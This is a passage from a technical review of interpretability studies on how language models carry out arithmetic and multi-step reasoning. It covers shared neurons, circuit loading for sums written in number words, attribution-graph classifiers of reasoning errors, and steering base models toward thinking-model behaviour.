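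The researchers ran two tests on the neurons common to all three lists. In the keep-only test, they set every other neuron in the late layers to its average activation. When they kept 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the model came close to its full performance on addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division improved more slowly as they kept more neurons. In the knockout test, they set only the shared neurons to their average activations. Performance fell quickly, whereas doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

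Neither test changed attention or the earlier layers. The results are good evidence that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, but the model could still process a story and a line of code differently before that stage.

The researchers also labelled each shared neuron with the patterns it responds to, such as results within a certain range or operands with a certain remainder. In Llama-3-8B, the labels matched exactly across all three formats for 53.9% of the addition neurons, but for 20.1% to 24.8% in the other operations. The average was 30.6%. This test is strict because a neuron can have several labels, and one extra label breaks the match. The Jaccard index, which gives credit for partial agreement, averaged 0.64. Shuffling the labels produced exact matches only 1% to 5% of the time, so the agreement isn't due to chance. But because the agreement is only partial, a shared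 neuron may function somewhat differently in each format.

A more serious limitation is that Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons only on problems the model had answered correctly. This ranking could not identify neurons that matter only when the model is wrong, so the overlap they measured cannot show whether errors involve separate neurons. Their evidence on errors comes from the transfer experiment.

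### Does the transfer carry the calculation or the answer?

Copying about 50 shared neurons per layer from a successful run repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, copying from stories repaired about 90% of failures, while copying from code gave less consistent results, which got worse as more neurons were copied.

The main doubt is still that the copied neurons may have supplied the finished answer, since 13 of the 16 patched layers are at or after the point where a classifier could read that answer. Sandoval's layer-10 transplant was at least early enough for later layers to respond to it.

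*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) reports that, as a control, Naganna and colleagues compared the matched donors with mismatched ones, which had the same operation but different numbers. The recovery rates above are for matched donors. Suppose the failed run is 44 + 22 and the mismatched donor is 31 + 12. If the failed run lacked only some general state, such as a signal to add, the mismatched donor should repair it about as well as a matched one. If the neurons carry the answer, the mismatched donor should move the model's output towards 43, the donor's own answer.

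The control can rule out a general state of that kind, but it can't separate the calculation from its result. Neurons that favour answers in the forties and answers ending in 3 will push towards 43 whether they help calculate the answer or only record it. For addition in Llama-3-8B, between 75% and 81% of the labels on shared neurons, depending on the format, describe the result rather than the numbers being added. Copying such neurons from a matched donor means copying a detailed description of the right answer.

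Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, show how quickly this changes from layer to layer. They gave short word problems to the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. At the last token, the operation appears at about layers 13 and 14, the numbers appear at layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs start computing the answer at layer 18. They then copied one layer's state from a problem about 5 + 3 into a run on a problem about 11 − 7.

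| Layer copied | What the donor's state contains | Answer that gains |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | The operation (add) | 18, from 11 + 7 |
| 15–16 | The operation and the donor's numbers | 8, from 5 + 3, while 18 falls back |
| 18 | The donor's calculation | 8, which levels off here |

Transplants at layers 13 and 14 changed what the model did with its own numbers. Transplants a few layers later brought in the donor's numbers and then the donor's answer. Cheng and colleagues copied whole states, while Naganna and colleagues copied selected neurons, so the timings may not match exactly. But the comparison suggests that a patch from layer 16 onwards is too late to show that the failed run could have finished the calculation itself.

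The operation signal in the early layers seems quite general. Cheng and colleagues copied it from a problem with letters in place of numbers, whose answer was x − y, into a run on 5 + 3, and this pushed the model's answer towards 2. The effect was about as strong when the two problems had unrelated stories.

A donor run with the same answer but a different operation would test Naganna and colleagues' late patches more directly. The failed run is again 44 + 22, but the donor is 70 − 4. If copying from that donor also produces 66, the patch supplies an answer and no addition is needed. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used controls of this kind on attention heads, and the results changed the interpretation.

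In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing a group of five attention heads damaged the model's answers to problems about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's own activation repaired 82% of the damage. This showed that the model needed the head, but not that the head encoded whether to add or subtract. To test that, Quirke copied the head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But a control activation, copied from a problem that required the same computation as the subtraction problem, raised it by 1.338, so the head carried something about the prompt in general.

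When Naganna and colleagues copied division neurons from code, larger sets repaired fewer errors. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that they copied only answers, since adding neurons representing the same correct answer should not have made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the larger sets included activity specific to code, which interfered with the final steps. If so, the copied neurons carried more than the answer, at least for division.

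Shan's own experiment shows one way to avoid the problem. Shan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the next or previous item in a sequence of integers or letters, measured how the activation at one number differed between "previous" and "next", and added that difference to a run on an unrelated letter. For the letter i, the answer should change from j to h, and neither letter appears in the number problem. Shan also patched only layers 20 and 21, because the answer itself began to transfer at layer 22.

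The intervention moved the model towards the right letter more than random directions of the same size or the wrong operation did. However, only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, sequences and operations passed every test. That is far below 97%, partly because the test was much stricter. Naganna and colleagues' transfer would be more convincing if it also worked with layers 16 and 17 alone.

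### The digit circuit and sums in words

De Varda and colleagues studied larger differences in format, with much higher failure rates. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Each problem had two or three terms of two or three digits, and half the problems required carrying. They tested 13 base models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and each prompt included one worked example in the same format as the problem.

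Their method for choosing units suits a model that is usually wrong. The common approach asks which units raise the score of the right answer, and so finds the circuit that would have produced it. De Varda and colleagues wanted the circuit the model had actually used, so they worked from the model's own answers. They paired each sum with a version in which plus and minus changed places. Suppose a model answers 64 to "forty-four plus twenty-two" and 22 to "forty-four minus twenty-two". For any run z, its preference is

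m(z) = log P(64 | z) − log P(22 | z)

This might be 4 on the plus version and −6 on the minus version. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

M(z) = (m(z) − m(minus version)) ÷ (m(plus version) − m(minus version))

A patch that raised the preference from −6 to −1 would score 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. Attribution estimates the effect on M of each MLP neuron at the last token, in every layer. The digit circuit is the 1% of these neurons with the highest average attribution on sums written in digits, and a worded sum's circuit loading is the total attribution of the digit circuit's neurons on that sum. A loading of 0.5 means that, by this estimate, changing the digit circuit's activations would move the model halfway from one of its answers to the other.

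This measure misses units that respond to the numbers but not the operation. Both versions contain the same numbers, so such a unit has the same activation in both and gets no attribution. The researchers also left out sums for which the model gave the same answer to both versions. That excludes any runs in which the model ignored the operation altogether, which may be some of the clearest failures.

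The results followed the same order in every model. The fourth column of the table shows the approximate share of the digit circuit that is also in the word circuit, calculated from the average Jaccard index.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard with the digit circuit | Share of the digit circuit in common | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models | Median correlation of loading and correctness across sums |
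|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Two random lists of this size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is about 14 times the chance level. It is still low, because seven eighths of the units that matter most for sums in digits are missing from the Italian list.

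Models whose English circuit had more in common with their digit circuit tended to be better at sums in English. But with only 13 models, the correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.92, and the interval for Italian includes zero. Several of the models belong to the same families. Better training could both improve a model's English sums and make the two circuits more similar, without the similarity causing the improvement.

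### Predicting failure

Comparing individual sums is more informative because it holds the model fixed. Almost every model relied more on the digit circuit for the sums in words that it got right than for those it got wrong. The correlation between reliance on the circuit and correctness was positive and significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian.

Low loading was a good predictor of failure, but high loading was only a modest predictor of success. Using the digit circuit therefore seems close to necessary for solving these sums, but it isn't enough.

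Attribution is an estimate, so the researchers checked it by patching. They ran the minus version of a sum and overwrote the digit circuit's activations with those from the plus version. The model was more likely to have solved the sum when this restored more of the original preference. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and stronger than for random units.

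This shows that the circuit had more influence on the sums the model got right, but its weaker influence on the others may not be why the model failed them. Sums with three terms or with carrying are harder in any format, and they might also depend less on the circuit. Comparing only sums of the same length and difficulty would help rule out this explanation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared how well loading predicts errors with how well entropy does, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They also compared loading with two classifiers trained on the model's activations to predict its errors on sums written in digits. In English, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, about as much as entropy (11.9%). Entropy did better in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Loading did at least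 as well as either classifier in all three languages, even though it requires no examples labelled right or wrong.

Entropy is the more practical warning sign because it is also far simpler to measure. Loading adds a clue about the cause by separating sums the model attempted with its arithmetic circuit from sums it answered some other way.

De Varda and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama-3.1-8B with samples in which 80% of the answers were right in each format. Loading on any format's circuit, not just the digit circuit, now predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. For example, loading on the Italian circuit predicted which sums in digits the model would solve. This would be odd if the circuits were separate, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that all four formats draw on shared arithmetic machinery to different degrees.

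### How both results can be true

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the amount of overlap.

| | Naganna and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 Llama models | 13 models from six families |
| Formats | Equations, stories, Python | Digits; English, Spanish and Italian number words |
| Operations | All four | Addition and subtraction |
| Runs used to choose units | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
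| Units compared | Top neurons in each late layer | Top 1% over all layers |
| Main question | Can neurons common to all formats do the job? | How much does each run use the digit circuit? |

Naganna and colleagues kept the neurons shared by all three formats and showed that these were enough to finish the calculation. De Varda and colleagues counted how many top units two formats shared. A small shared core could be enough to finish the calculation even if it made up a minor part of each format's top units. That would fit the suggestion by Kisako and colleagues that a few connections may carry out much of the computation in several tasks.

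Choosing a circuit's units from incorrect runs also lowers the overlap. When a model gets 93% of its Italian sums wrong, its Italian circuit mostly reflects how it produces wrong answers. Naganna and colleagues compared only correct runs, which should look more alike if the model has one method that gets sums right.

The failures may also differ in kind. Naganna and colleagues transferred activations into failed runs on equations, where the numbers are already in digits and Llama-3-8B solves three quarters of the multiplication problems. Those runs probably engage the arithmetic neurons and then go slightly wrong. A model that reads "quarantaquattro più ventidue" first has to turn the words into quantities. If that step fails or finishes late, the arithmetic neurons don't receive the quantities they need to compute the answer.

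How well a model handles sums written in words seems to depend heavily on the size of the numbers. Llama-3.1-8B got 96.0% of Kisako and colleagues' sums right when they were written in digits and 85.2% when they were written in words. On de Varda and colleagues' sums, it got about 97% right in digits but at most 38% in words. Kisako and colleagues' version is easier because they used smaller numbers and scored only the first token of the answer. So a model that can use its arithmetic circuit on sums written in words can still fail to use it when the numbers are longer.

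#### When the input arrives too late

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a failure that begins before the shared stage. It tested three models on the same problems presented as text and as images, such as counting the bananas in a list of objects or in a picture of them. The models usually did better with text. On average, the circuits for the two versions shared only 18% of their components.

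The researchers split each circuit into the parts that process the data (the list or image), the question and the final answer. They then swapped one part at a time between the text and image circuits and measured how well the combined circuit performed.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and image | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Performance fell to the level of random components |
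| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

The components that handled the question and the answer could be swapped between the image and text versions of a task, even though the two versions shared few of them. The important difference was in how the models processed the image or text itself. Activations for an image gradually became more like those for the matching text, but mostly in late layers, after the model had already moved information from the image to later tokens.

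To test this, the researchers took the image's activations from a late layer and put them back into an earlier one, so the model could process them again in their more text-like form. When they used the best pair of layers for each case, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with text. Giving text the same extra processing usually helped less. Most of the gap remained, so the late appearance of the text-like form can explain only part of it.

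The same thing may happen with number words. De Varda and colleagues measured only the last token, so if a model converted "forty-four" in a late layer, they would see low loading on the digit circuit even though the fault was at an earlier token. Nobody appears to have tried moving late activations of number words back to an earlier layer, which would be an easy test to run. If it raised both circuit loading and accuracy, late conversion would explain why the circuit had gone unused.

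### Why an unused circuit is a different kind of failure

The two possibilities Naganna and colleagues describe are distinct circuits and different activation states of one circuit. Low loading doesn't clearly fit either. A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the arithmetic units normally add 3 to the right answer's lead, while other units, active in every run, subtract 1. Those other units might raise the scores of common numbers or repeat a number from the prompt. In the last row, some units that are active only in errors subtract another 6.

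| Run | Lead of the right answer | Arithmetic units doubled | Arithmetic units copied from the correct run | Error-only units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 − 1 = +2 | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Circuit too weak | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | +0.6 | +2 | −0.2 |
| Circuit not recruited | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Separate error circuit | 3 − 1 − 6 = −4 | −1 | −4 | +2 |

When the arithmetic units are inactive, the other units determine the answer. Those units are just as active in correct runs, where the arithmetic units outweigh them, so they aren't an error circuit. The arithmetic units have no signal to amplify, so their circuit isn't merely weak either. In a real model the activations will rarely be exactly zero, so a more useful test is whether any amount of amplification produces the right answer.

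As the fourth column shows, copying the arithmetic units repairs the run whether the circuit was weak or unused, so the 97% recovery rate in Naganna and colleagues' transfer is compatible with both. That rate is evidence against an error circuit that overrides correctly working arithmetic units, because overwriting those units with the values they already had would change nothing. It doesn't rule out an error circuit that acts earlier by disturbing the input to the arithmetic units, because the copy would hide that circuit's effect.

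De Varda and colleagues also have some evidence on error-only units. In Llama-3.1-8B, they built a digit circuit from 1,600 sums the model got right and another from 400 it got wrong. Loading on the circuit built from correct sums predicted correctness on worded sums as well as before, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.38. Loading on the circuit built from incorrect sums hardly predicted it (−0.05 for English, 0.11 for Spanish and 0.10 for Italian).

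The highest-ranked units in incorrect runs therefore seem to differ from those in correct runs, as we would expect if errors had a separate circuit. But the correlations were close to zero. If those units caused errors in all formats, more loading on them should have meant more errors, and the correlations would have been clearly negative. It seems more likely that the model goes wrong in many different ways, so averaging the incorrect runs leaves no consistent set of units. There were also fewer incorrect sums, which would make the circuit estimated from them noisier.

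#### A circuit that was only too weak

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives an example of a circuit that differs in strength between failure and success. The task was to continue a pattern of arbitrary words, such as A–B–A, after seeing examples with other words. Google's Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one example and 99% of the time with ten. The same few attention heads had the largest effects throughout, and those effects grew by up to eight times. No new group of heads became active when the model began to succeed.

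She then copied the heads' outputs from runs with ten examples into runs with one, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Copying only the outputs of the last group of heads, which retrieve the answer, raised it to 67%, so part of the gain may have come from supplying the answer, as in the arithmetic transfer.

Wessel could test for this because the rule in her task doesn't depend on the words. She copied the middle group of heads, which carry the rule, from donors that followed the same pattern with entirely different words and so didn't contain the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these donors raised accuracy on A–B–A from 60% to 83%, as much as donors with the same words did. In Gemma, they had about two thirds of the effect of same-word donors, so some of what those heads carry in that model does depend on the words.

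Her failed runs contained too few examples, whereas a reworded sum contains all the information the model needs, so the result doesn't establish that arithmetic failures are of the same kind. It does show that the explanation is testable, and that a model can fail four times out of five while already using the right circuit.

### An experiment that could decide

One could combine the strengths of these studies in an experiment on a single model. Llama-3.1-8B would suit this because it solves about 97% of de Varda and colleagues' sums in digits and at most 38% in any of the word formats. For any given language, it must therefore solve at least 1,180 of the 2,000 sums in digits but fail on them in words, which is plenty for the comparison.

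The researcher would select units using half of these sums, treating correct and incorrect runs separately, and keep the other half for testing. Selecting from both kinds of run makes it possible to find units involved only in errors. The researcher would then sort the failed runs by circuit loading, because failures at low and high loading may have different causes that an average over all failures could hide.

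On each failed run, the researcher would first multiply the activations of the shared arithmetic units by a range of factors and track the right answer's lead over other answers. As a control, the researcher would boost the same number of random units. If a moderate boost to the shared units fixed the error, that would mean the circuit was working but too weak. The researcher would then ablate any units that had mattered only in incorrect runs. If this fixed the errors and left correct runs intact, it would be direct evidence of a separate error circuit.

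If neither worked, the circuit may not have received the input it needed, and the timings from Cheng and colleagues suggest how to find out what was missing. Copying the activations at layers 13 and 14 from a sum with the same operation but different numbers would supply the operation without the answer. If the model then solved its own sum, it had failed to identify the operation. If it didn't, the researcher could run the model on the same numbers written as digits and copy each number's activations to the matching number word, before the last token begins to read them. If that fixed the answer, it would mean that the arithmetic circuit worked but had gone unused because the numbers never reached it in a usable form.

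Late patches would still be useful as a comparison, provided they included same-answer donors such as 70 − 4 for 44 + 22. If, from layer 16 onwards, those donors worked as well as matched ones, a high recovery rate in late layers would be little evidence of which circuit had failed. If amplification repaired the failures with high loading but not those with low loading, both groups of researchers would be right about the failures they studied. Errors on equations would come from a circuit in the wrong state, and most errors on number words would come from a circuit the model had hardly used.

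## Do correct and incorrect reasoning steps differ in how features connect?

The arithmetic studies compared lists of neurons, which leave out the connections between them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked at connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Sandoval used. They had the model solve problems by writing out its working (a chain of thought). They drew a graph of the features behind each step, then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using only summary statistics of the graphs.

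### From a written step to a graph

The researchers first replaced every MLP in the model with a transcoder, so that each MLP's output became a sum of a few features. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, at most 128 of which could be active at a token.

They then drew an attribution graph for each step, using the tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues. The nodes are the tokens so far, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Each edge is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. The full graph is too large to be useful, so they kept only the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output.

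The pruned graph gives a fixed set of numbers, such as how many features remain, how active they are and how densely they connect. The classifier combines many small decision trees and uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The problems were arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, Boolean expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", and school-level word problems from GSM8K. For the first two, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be sound in itself and still use a wrong number.

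### How well the graphs predict errors

| | Arithmetic | Boolean | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 155,434 | 126,624 | 8,737 |
| Incorrect steps | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of the graph classifier | 92.47 | 75.87 | 70.17 |
| AUROC of the best baseline | 76.45 | 58.81 | 62.55 |
| Correct steps flagged when the classifier catches 95% of errors | 37.09% | 79.17% | 79.61% |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the classifier gives a randomly chosen incorrect step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50. The graph classifier beat every baseline on all three sets, and by 16 points on arithmetic.

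Even when AUROC is high, most flagged steps can be correct, because errors are rare. Of 10,000 Boolean steps, about 20 are incorrect. A threshold that catches 19 of them also flags about 7,900 correct steps, so only 0.24% of the flagged steps are errors. A classifier that caught the same 19 errors but flagged only 1% of correct steps would still flag about 100 correct steps. On arithmetic, where errors are six times as common and the classifier is better, the same calculation shows that 3% of flagged steps are errors.

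Rare errors also make the Boolean result less certain. Zhao and colleagues held out a fifth of the steps for testing, so the test set has only about 50 incorrect steps. A 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 75.87 would run from roughly 68 to 84.

The baselines may have been too easy to beat. All but two were single numbers that needed no training, such as the probability of the most likely token. The other two were probes trained on the model's hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at each layer). They scored between 53 and 56, and on two of the three sets they did best with the token embeddings, which come before any of the model's computation.

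Probes can do much better on this model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a complete solution to a harder maths problem was wrong, and it scored 81.1 on new problems. Judging a whole solution is a different task from judging one step, so the results don't conflict outright, but the graphs' advantage over hidden states is probably smaller than Zhao and colleagues' comparison suggests.

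### Counts and strengths more than connections

To see what the classifier relied on, the researchers removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained it on arithmetic.

| Statistics removed | Examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.47 |
| Connections | Density of edges, hubs, shortest path from a prompt token to the output | 90.89 |
| Whole graph | Number of features left after pruning, probability of the top token | 89.62 |
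| Individual nodes | Average and maximum activation, influence on the output, active features per layer | 88.31 |

The classifier could tell correct from incorrect steps nearly as well without the statistics on connections, and removing them hurt its performance less than removing any other family of statistics. The families overlap, since the number of features limits how they can connect, so this test may understate what connections contribute.

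These statistics don't identify the features in the graph. The classifier receives the number of active features in a layer, such as 40, but not whether those features represent multiplication or punctuation. Graphs can therefore be distinct even when they share many features.

Suppose the same ten features are active in a correct and an incorrect step. In the correct step, each has 10% of the influence on the output, so pruning to 80% keeps eight of them. In the incorrect step, one feature has 82% and the other nine have 2% each, so pruning keeps one. The classifier would receive graphs of different sizes, even though the same features were active in both steps. If the incorrect step instead used ten different features with the same strengths and connections as the correct step's, the two graphs would have identical statistics but no features in common.

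So the classifier's success can't show whether errors have their own components. But it supplements an overlap count with evidence from thousands of steps that the influence on the output has a different pattern when the model errs.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted the graphs in two dimensions. The incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones, and some regions contained only correct steps. The researchers suggest that many errors are "near misses", computed in almost the same way as valid steps. This is consistent with shared components, but correct steps outnumber incorrect ones by at least 14 to 1, so they would spread more widely even if both kinds came from the same distribution.

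Connections differed more clearly in a study of question answering from retrieved documents. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew attribution graphs for Llama-3 8B Instruct, combining all the features at each token into a single node per layer. In three sets of questions, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and influence spread over more nodes than those for incorrect answers. The pattern was similar in Qwen3 8B.

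Guo and colleagues then changed how strongly tokens attended to one another, without altering any feature directly. In early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened attention between the question and the text the model was writing. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of 34 questions. One would expect such a change to help if the model's components worked properly but received the wrong mix of information. The researchers compared it only with the unmodified model, so other changes to attention might have helped as much.

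### Do errors look alike across tasks?

If errors had a common signature, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should recognise errors in another. It mostly didn't.

| Trained on | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on Boolean | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 61.58 | 57.04 |
| Boolean | 69.59 | 75.87 | 44.37 |
| GSM8K | 55.11 | 45.77 | 70.17 |
| All three | 90.51 | 65.18 | 70.62 |

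Arithmetic and Boolean problems shared some of the patterns that accompanied errors, perhaps because both involve working through nested brackets. Between Boolean problems and GSM8K, the scores fell below 50, so the patterns that accompanied errors in one set appeared slightly more often with correct steps in the other.

This is weak evidence against a single error circuit that activates whenever the model reasons badly, because the statistics could change with the length and style of the text even if the same error features were active in every task. It is not evidence for or against each task having its own error circuit.

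### Changing a single feature

Zhao and colleagues also corrected two arithmetic errors by changing one transcoder feature in each.

| Expression | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) | 7 × 14 = 98, then 98 + 7 = 105 | Set a multiplication feature to zero | 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147 |
| −(5 + (4 × 9)) | −1 − 41 = −42 | Amplified a multiplication feature | −1 × 41 = −41 |

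In the first case, the classifier flagged the step, and the most important statistics pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer. The researchers traced this to feature 91814 in the last layer, which is strongly associated with multiplication. In the second case, they inferred that the signal to multiply was too weak.

These examples are one success of each kind. The researchers don't report how many other cases they tried or any control, such as changing another equally active feature.

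In both failed steps, the model calculated correctly (7 × 14 is 98 and −1 − 41 is −42) but chose the wrong operation. In the first case, that choice appeared in the text as the word "Multiply". A last-layer feature can directly affect only the next token, because no later layer remains to use it. Setting it to zero may have made the model write "Add" instead and then continue correctly from that word. An easy control would be to ban the word "Multiply" at that point. If that also led to 147, the repair would be weak evidence about the calculation inside the model.

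In the first case, the model's next step after the repair was to multiply 7 by 21. The feature that had helped cause the error was therefore presumably useful one step later, although Zhao and colleagues don't report how active it was there. It looks like a sound component that was active too early, as we would expect if correct and incorrect reasoning share components rather than use separate circuits. Correcting the second error required a stronger multiplication signal, so permanently weakening such features would be a poor general repair.

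### Does the signal come from the computation or the problem?

The graphs might reflect the kind of problem the model is working on rather than what went wrong. Large numbers, long expressions and unusual wording could change the graph statistics and also make errors more likely. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. The graph classifier still performed best at each level, so the number of operators can't fully explain its advantage. But they didn't compare it with a classifier trained on the text alone.

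This comparison matters more because the researchers drew the graph at the last token of a finished step, where the model is predicting what comes next. The graph therefore describes how the model continued after reading "7 × 14 = 98", not how it produced the 98. Some of the signal may come from the model's reaction to an error it has already written.

They also tried building the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model began the step in question. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean problems, but was essentially unchanged on GSM8K, at 70.32. The model may already have been committed to a wrong approach by then, but the graph may also have reflected the problem's difficulty.

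*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison between a hidden-state probe and a classifier that used only properties of the text. Both predicted whether solutions to hard maths problems would be correct, in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe scored 81 in both models. The classifier, which used eleven properties such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 78 and 77.

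The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would need a lead of 5 points to count as using information in the hidden states, and the probe fell short of that. Adding its score to the text properties still improved the predictions by 3 to 4 points, so the score contained some information that those properties did not.

Finding the step where a solution failed was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model repeatedly from different points in each wrong solution. They defined the failing step as the first one where the success rate was at most 10% and remained so at every later point they tested. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. A rule that used only the solution's length, always choosing a step about the same fraction of the way through, came that close 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the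 rule in any of ten runs, although averaging five probes gave a small advantage in one of two set-ups.

The hidden states may contain more than these probes found. Because of an indexing error, the researchers read them too early in the text, and for about half of the solutions, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. It is also uncertain which steps failed, since the researchers restarted the model only 4 to 16 times from each point.

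A probe that detects errors may not distinguish between kinds of error. Subhnil and colleagues compared solutions that failed at a particular step with solutions that remained recoverable throughout but still ended in a wrong answer. In the larger model, one probe scored the first kind higher 76% of the time, while another probe trained on the same hidden states did so only 40% of the time. The probes differed in their labels and training, so the ranking depended on how the researchers built them.

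Knowing which features were active helped more. Subhnil and colleagues gave a classifier the active transcoder features from failed solutions and used it to separate problems the model could rarely solve from those where it went wrong at one step. In the larger model, the classifier scored 72.1, against 66.6 for the best baseline without hidden states and 64.6 for the same method on raw hidden states. The baselines included the wording of the question. These results suggest that feature identity, which Zhao and colleagues' statistics discard, carries information about how a model fails. But the transcoders also gave the classifier 40 times as many inputs as the hidden states did, and the researchers didn't test an equal number of random features.

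Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty. Yuan and colleagues did this for 24 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved on some attempts but not others. Their probe gave the wrong solutions an average error score of 0.561 and the right ones 0.363, so it was detecting more than problem difficulty. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5-14B (0.502 against 0.454).

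Results from code are less encouraging. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested several ways to predict whether a model's program was correct. The predictors transferred to a new set of problems largely because they detected which problems the model tended to fail. They were much worse at identifying the correct program among several attempts at the same problem.

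Researchers could test Zhao and colleagues' classifier in the same way, by sampling many solutions to each expression and comparing only steps that begin from the same partial result. If the graphs still separated correct steps from incorrect ones, the separation could not be due to the difficulty of the expression or the text before the step.

### How a separate circuit would appear in the graphs

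A search for a separate error circuit would have to keep the identities of the features. The arithmetic set contains about 1,900 incorrect steps, each from a different solution. Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled steps and transcoders, so one could search half of the data for features that influence the output in incorrect steps but not in correct steps with the same operation and similar numbers.

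Some features will appear only in incorrect steps by chance. The 32 layers have more than four million features, many of them rarely active. If 100,000 features each appeared in only one step's graph, about 1,200 of them would appear only in an incorrect step, because 1.2% of steps are incorrect. A feature that appeared in five separate solutions, always in an incorrect step, would be a far better candidate, since that would happen by chance only about once in four billion times.

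The candidate features should then appear in errors in the other half of the data and feed into one another, as the parts of a circuit do. Setting them to zero should correct those errors and leave correct steps intact, and activating them in correct steps should produce the same kind of mistake. The graphs for this test should end at the token where the model first writes the wrong number or operation, so that they trace the error and not the text after it.

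## Does better reasoning need new components or better use of existing ones?

Some language models receive extra training to write long reasoning before they answer. These "thinking models" solve many problems that the base models they started from get wrong. The training may have built new components, or it may have taught the models to use existing ones at better moments.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the second possibility, better use of existing components, by trying to make base models reason like thinking models without changing their weights. They studied nine pairs of base and thinking models. Four of the thinking models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Four had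 learned by distillation, imitating solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

### Steering a base model at chosen moments

The researchers first built a list of reasoning behaviours by averaging each thinking model's activations over every sentence it wrote and training a very small SAE on the averages. The SAEs they selected had 5 to 15 features, so each feature worked as a cluster of similar sentences, which a language model then named. For a distilled Llama model, an earlier version of the paper lists clusters such as "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps". Instability is less of a concern at this size than in large SAEs, because 93.3% of one SAE's features reappeared when the researchers retrained it with different random seeds.

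They then trained one vector per behaviour in the base model. They ran the base model over the thinking model's solutions, found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vectors to make the base model predict the thinking model's token.

To solve a new problem, the base model writes the solution while the thinking model follows along. Where both prefer the same next token, nothing changes. Where they disagree, the SAE identifies the behaviour that is most active in the thinking model, and the base model's activation becomes

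steered activation = activation + strength × behaviour vector

A small network sets the strength, and the base model then picks the token. The researchers measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

They tested it on GSM8K, on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and on 1,000 other problems from the same source as MATH500.

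| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
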